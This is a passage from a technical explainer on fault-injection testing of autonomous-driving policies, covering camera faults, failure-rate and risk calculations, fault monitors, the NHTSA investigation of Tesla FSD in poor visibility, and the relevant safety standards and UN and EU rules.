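The average distance between the planned path and the recorded one rose only from 2.00 m with clean images to 2.30 m under the strongest noise. Yet the paper also reports that 70.6 per cent of the plans under this noise differed from the clean-image plan by more than 5 m, which it describes as enough to cross several lanes on a motorway. The formula appears to take the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 points of the path, so a path shifted by 0.625 m at every point would count as a 5 m deviation. That shift would not be a boundary exit for the invented car, which has 1.1 m free on each side.

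The explanations may be more useful as a warning. When a perturbation changed the wording of the explanation, the plan moved about five times as far on average as when the wording stayed the same. In one example, the model generated an explanation that no longer included the vehicle ahead and said nothing needed attention. But this warning depends on comparing explanations for clean and altered copies of the same image, and a car with a faulty camera has no clean copy. It also works worst when the fault is severe. Under the strongest noise, it missed 37 per cent of large deviations and gave a false alarm in 27 per cent of the other cases.

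Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026), in *PriorEye*, gave driving policies stored street-level photographs of the route ahead, which mud on the car's lens can't spoil. They tested the policies on the second version of NAVSIM, which is partly simulated. It scores the planned path first on real recordings and then on synthetic views of the scene, but the policy never drives continuously. The researchers created the faults by laying pictures of fingerprints, handprints, frost and mud over the camera images.

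Under heavy mud, one policy's score fell from 44.9 to 21.0 without the photographs and from 48.6 to 32.8 with them. Under frost, both versions lost about ten points, so the photographs raised the score but didn't reduce the drop. The method uses the car's position to find the right photographs, and that position stayed correct throughout the test. On a real car, a fault that also affected the position could make the method retrieve the wrong photographs.

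### When a real-car test is worth its cost

| Test | What a developer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | the fault changes the policy's output | whether the car recovers or fails |
| Replay on the car's computer | the software keeps up with the sensor | how the car drives |
| Simulation | how failures depend on severity, timing and road | whether real images and steering give the same result |
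| Real car with injected faults | this car fails, or copes, on this road | how often it would fail elsewhere |
| Real car with a physical fault | whether the injected version was realistic | how other examples of the fault behave |

Real driving is too slow for estimating low failure rates. The 2026 study took more than 48 hours of driving over several months, although its 119 test drives would have taken less than three hours in total even if each had covered the whole street. If one drive of the invented car takes ten minutes on a test track, including setup, the 299 drives needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent would take about 50 hours for a single fault. Simulation is better for estimating such low rates, and a few real drives can be used to check whether the simulator is reliable.

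Tests on the real vehicle should include settings that the simulated car passed as well as ones it failed. Tian and colleagues reproduced FADE's results on a real car, using paper and confetti on the lens and cardboard boxes as road users. They repeated only failures from simulation, so they could not discover any failures that the simulation had missed.

For the invented car, I would start with the frozen image, because the outcome depends on how quickly a real car steers back. The tester could paint the lane on a wide, empty surface, so that leaving it does no damage, and drive ten times with a healthy camera, ten with a half-second freeze and ten with a one-second freeze, which takes five hours. If the simulator predicts that the car will stay in its lane after a half-second freeze, but the real car leaves it in four of the ten drives, the developer should correct the simulator before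 using any of its failure rates for freezes. It would be reassuring if the real car stayed in its lane in all ten, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

A real-car test is most useful after the developer has repaired the policy and it passes in simulation, just before it drives on a road with other people. The test is less useful when the policy still fails badly in simulation and the developer already plans to repair it.

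## Using the results in a safety argument

HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, describes a safety argument as a structured account of why the evidence about a vehicle is complete enough to support the claim that it is acceptably safe. A conditional failure rate is only part of that evidence, because it does not measure how often the fault occurs or how much harm each failure does.

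### From a failure rate to a risk

For faults that clear within seconds, the calculation is a sum over all the faults on the list:

risk per hour = sum of fault frequency × P(failure | fault) × harm of the failure

Suppose the invented car's image freezes 0.0001 times an hour, or once every 10,000 hours. On 100 roads that the car completes with a healthy camera, injected freezes like those in service make it leave its lane 20 times. Freezes therefore make the car leave its lane 0.0001 × 0.20 = 0.00002 times an hour, or once every 50,000 hours. At 8 m/s, that is once every 1.44 million km.

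If a fault has several possible outcomes, each one gets its own term. In the table, a boundary exit is 1 unit of harm and a collision is 20.

| Invented fault | Faults per 100,000 hours | Exits per fault | Collisions per fault | Harm per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen image | 10 | 20% | 1% | 4.0 |
| Delayed image | 100 | 3% | 0.5% | 13.0 |
| Image missing for two seconds | 5 | 30% | 4% | 5.5 |

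The delayed image looks like the mildest fault in the test but does the most harm because it happens most often. The factor of 20 is a value judgement, so the report should also give exits and collisions separately.

The frequency and the failure rate must refer to the same set of faults. In the earlier example of a two-second freeze, multiplying the frequency of all freezes by the failure rate of those that begin at a bend would overstate the risk by a factor of 25.

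Long-lasting faults create the opposite error. In the invented results, dirt on the lens led to 11 exits and collisions in 100 drives of 25 seconds. If the dirt stays on for an hour, the car completes the equivalent of 144 such drives and will almost certainly leave its lane, so the probability of failure per fault is close to 100 per cent rather than 11 per cent.

### How often sensors fail in service

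The fault frequency is usually much less certain than the failure rate. Suppose the figure of 0.0001 an hour comes from a fleet's logs, which contain two freezes in 20,000 hours. If freezes occur independently at a steady rate, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.000012 to 0.00036 an hour, a thirtyfold range. For a failure rate estimated from 20 failures in 100 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 13 to 29 per cent, a little more than a factor of two.

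| Invented calculation | Boundary exits per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2.0 |
| Failure rate at the ends of its interval | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Same, after 1,000 trials instead of 100 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Fault frequency at the ends of its interval | 0.24 to 7.2 |

Another 900 trials would hardly improve the risk estimate, so the developer should collect more hours of logs instead. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the freeze rate is below 0.0001 per hour takes about 30,000 logged hours without a freeze. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would take five to six weeks to log that many. The cars also need software that can recognise a freeze, or the logs won't record any.

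Public data on how often camera and LiDAR faults occur are scarce, which is why Ceccarelli and Secci could not rank their camera failures by risk. Crash investigations are the nearest substitute, but they include only the faults that ended in a crash. Nine crashes could result from 900 faults if one fault in 100 causes a crash, or from 90,000 if one in 10,000 does.

### The American investigation of crashes in poor visibility

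The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating nine such crashes, all involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise. One person died and another was injured. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that 3.2 million vehicles have the system and lists six more incidents that may be related.

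The investigation concerns FSD's "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

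These findings concern individual crashes. The agency has raised concerns about the monitor but has not concluded that it is defective, and the documents do not report how often views were degraded. Tesla also described gaps in its data that the agency thinks could have led to under-reporting.

The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, are a good checklist for a fault test. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. It requested the monitor's counts of correct and false detections, and the distance driven each month in each driving mode. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the requests from August to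 23 September, but not for those on timing and mileage.

In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact or established that a limited view caused the crash, so the crash is not yet evidence about visibility.

Glare, fog and dust are not sensor faults as defined here, but the driver needs a timely warning whether sun glare or mud obscures the camera's view.

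### The time between fault and hazard

How early a warning must come depends on how quickly the fault becomes dangerous. The fault tolerant time interval is the time that a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving* (Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues, 2017) shows how to derive this interval from fault injection.

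One study simulated a narrow urban vehicle that steered by satellite position, using a conventional controller instead of a learned policy. The vehicle took a bend at a city junction at up to 45 km/h. The researchers first recorded a clean run, then injected position and steering faults of different durations. A run passed if the steering stayed below its limit and the vehicle stayed within 0.655 m of its path, which is half the difference between the lane width (2.5 m) and the vehicle width (1.19 m). The interval is the longest fault duration for which the run still passes.

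The worst cases gave 645 milliseconds for steering faults and 625 milliseconds for faults in the position data. But the paper concludes that the vehicle can tolerate a permanent loss of satellite position for only 177 milliseconds, and it does not explain the difference. A vehicle that starts in the middle of its lane and parallel to it would have to accelerate sideways at about 42 m/s², more than four times gravity, to move 0.655 m in that time. The 177 milliseconds therefore probably comes from the steering limit, while the two longer times are plausible for leaving the lane. The interval depends on which hazard the tester chooses, so a report should name the hazard along with the time.

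The monitor must detect the fault and the car must respond within the interval. In the earlier hypothetical example, the car loses its image at a bend and brakes in a straight line from 8 m/s, with about 5.4 m before it crosses the lane edge.

| Braking begins after | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.4 m | 5.9 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 4.6 m | 7.0 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 3.8 m | 8.4 m/s² |
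| 0.3 s | 3.0 m | 10.7 m/s² |

Ordinary tyres on a dry road allow braking at roughly 8 to 10 m/s², so the monitor has about three to five camera frames to react. A better fallback would steer as well as brake. If the policy output a planned path instead of a single steering command, the car could follow the last good path while braking gently, at 2 m/s². It would stop in 16 m, plus 0.4 m for every frame the monitor takes to react.

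For a fault that develops slowly, such as dirt building up on the lens, the car can gain time by driving more slowly. HORIBA MIRA describes degraded modes that restrict speed, rule out some manoeuvres or avoid parts of the route. At 4 m/s, the invented car would take almost 1.9 seconds, instead of 0.94, to drift over the lane edge after its image freezes at the bend.

### What a monitor adds to the sum

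With a monitor, the freeze has two terms in the risk sum. If d is the share of freezes that the monitor detects in time:

exits per hour = fault frequency × [ (1 − d) × P(exit | missed) + d × P(exit | fallback) ]

Suppose the monitor detects 90 per cent of freezes in time, and the car leaves its lane in 2 per cent of the fallback stops that follow. If a missed freeze is as likely to cause a lane exit as the average freeze, the rate is 0.0001 × (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.0000038 lane exits an hour, about a fifth of the rate without a monitor.

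That assumption may be too optimistic, because a monitor that waits for several identical frames easily catches long freezes on straight roads but may react too late in a bend. If every missed freeze caused an exit, the exit rate would be 0.0000118, more than half its earlier value. An average detection rate over all freezes would not show this, so the tester should measure detection separately for the freezes that make the unprotected policy fail.

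False alarms also add risk. If the monitor stops the car for no reason once in 100 hours, it makes 100 false stops for every real freeze. If one false stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, false stops cause one collision per 100,000 hours, or 20 units of harm on the earlier scale. Without a monitor, all the freezes together caused only 4 units. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real faults. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what trade-offs it observed when it made such changes.

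Testing the policy alone gives the 20 per cent in this calculation, and replaying recordings through the monitor can give a first estimate of the 90 per cent. The 2 per cent depends on the brakes, the speed, the road and the software that takes over, so the tester has to run the whole system to measure it. The injector must then alter the image before it reaches either the policy or the monitor. If the monitor still receives clean images, it will wrongly appear useless.

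The tester should also check for causes that disrupt the sensor data and also disable the monitor meant to detect the fault. For example, if the images freeze because a computer has stalled, a monitor running on the same computer will stop too. An injector that only repeats images won't reproduce this. In a driver-assistance system, the driver is also part of the fallback, and a test that ends when the alert appears does not measure whether the driver notices it and steers in time.

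### What standards ask of fault tests

The functional-safety standard ISO 26262 recommends fault injection. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues described the edition in force before the 2018 revision. Early in development, engineers use fault injection to check whether the specification covers what should happen when something breaks. Later they use it to check the safety mechanisms, which normal driving never activates. The standard mentions fault injection for the whole system, the hardware and the software. For the invented car, the most relevant evidence would show that the monitor and the safe stop work when the image freezes.

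Under the standard, engineers decide how strict the safety requirements should be by rating each hazard on its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well someone can control the outcome. These three ratings, rather than the numerical sum above, determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Fault injection can supply evidence for the controllability rating, which engineers otherwise have to judge.

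ISO 21448 covers the dangerous behavior that a system relying on sensing its environment can show even without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses (ISO, 2022). For example, low sun can blind a working camera. Tests of broken cameras alone therefore do not cover this standard. The same injector can add glare to the images, but those results belong in the part of the argument about the limits of the design.

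ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components in vehicles. It calls for a safety argument that covers the component's data and training as well as its tests, so a low failure rate under injected faults is not enough by itself. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, lets the developer choose the tests and sets no maximum failure rate, but the safety case must still cover sensor faults and how the system responds to them.

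### What the UN and EU rules require

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. CTV News reported that the same requirements appear in two sets of rules because they come under two international agreements. One set, the draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations notified member countries of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

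GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises what the rules require from manufacturers:

- a system for managing safety
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case for the entire driving task
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go into service.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to justify for itself how many frozen-image trials to run and how many failures are acceptable.

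According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, an amendment proposed in June 2026 during the drafting process calls for a description of how the system responds to failures, for example through fallback or redundancy, and for documentation of each simulation tool's limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes another drafting proposal, to read "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" as any failure in the system's ability to drive under its intended conditions. This would include faults inside the driving system and faults that trigger no warning, so a manufacturer could not test only the faults that the car reports.

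A fault test can count stops in unsafe places, which the reporting rules may miss. The UN text's term for a safe stop is a "mitigated risk condition", and manufacturers must report when a car needs one but fails to reach it. According to a proposal from the engineering society SAE, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the text does not require a report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend might never appear in the statistics, so developers should record where each stop happens in both their tests and their fleet logs.

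*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already in force and sets European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Its recitals on EUR-Lex mention criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results. A fault campaign run only in simulation therefore needs evidence that the simulator is reliable, such as a comparison with real drives.

### The faults that nobody listed

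A critic can object that the most dangerous faults are the ones nobody thought of. The risk sum gives an unlisted fault a risk of zero, so a short list produces a low total. A developer could make the car look safer by leaving a fault out.

The fleet's logs can be used to estimate roughly how many faults are of types not yet seen. Suppose they contain 200 faults of all kinds in 20,000 hours, most of them minor, and six types of fault appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of types seen once by the total number of faults, so about 6/200, or 3 per cent, of future faults should be of unseen types. That is 30 such faults per 100,000 hours, three times as many as the freezes. If a fifth of them also caused boundary exits, they would add 6 exits per 100,000 hours. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and the estimate leaves out faults that the logging can't detect.

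The objection is right about the total risk, but the tests still provide evidence about the risks they cover. An unforeseen cause may also have an effect that the tests already cover. For example, a new software bug that freezes the image affects the policy the same way as a stalled processor, so a freeze test covers both if the timing is similar. A fallback that checks whether the camera data are plausible can also work without identifying the cause.

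The Tesla crashes also show that known problems can go unsolved. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust relatively common, and testing for them did not require discovering a new kind of fault.

Defenders of fault testing reply that it was never meant to cover everything. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the approval of BMW's first system that drives itself under limited conditions. That framework covers performance limits and gaps in the specification as well as hardware and software faults. Safety-case guidance from the University of York likewise makes managing hazardous failures one stage, after separate stages for safety requirements and design.

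This reply works only if the other evidence exists and the argument accounts for unlisted faults. Suppose the developer's target is at most 10 boundary exits per 100,000 hours. The three faults in the first table cause 6.5, which would meet the target if the list were complete. Unlisted faults cause an estimated 6 more, which brings the total to 12.5, so the car misses the target.
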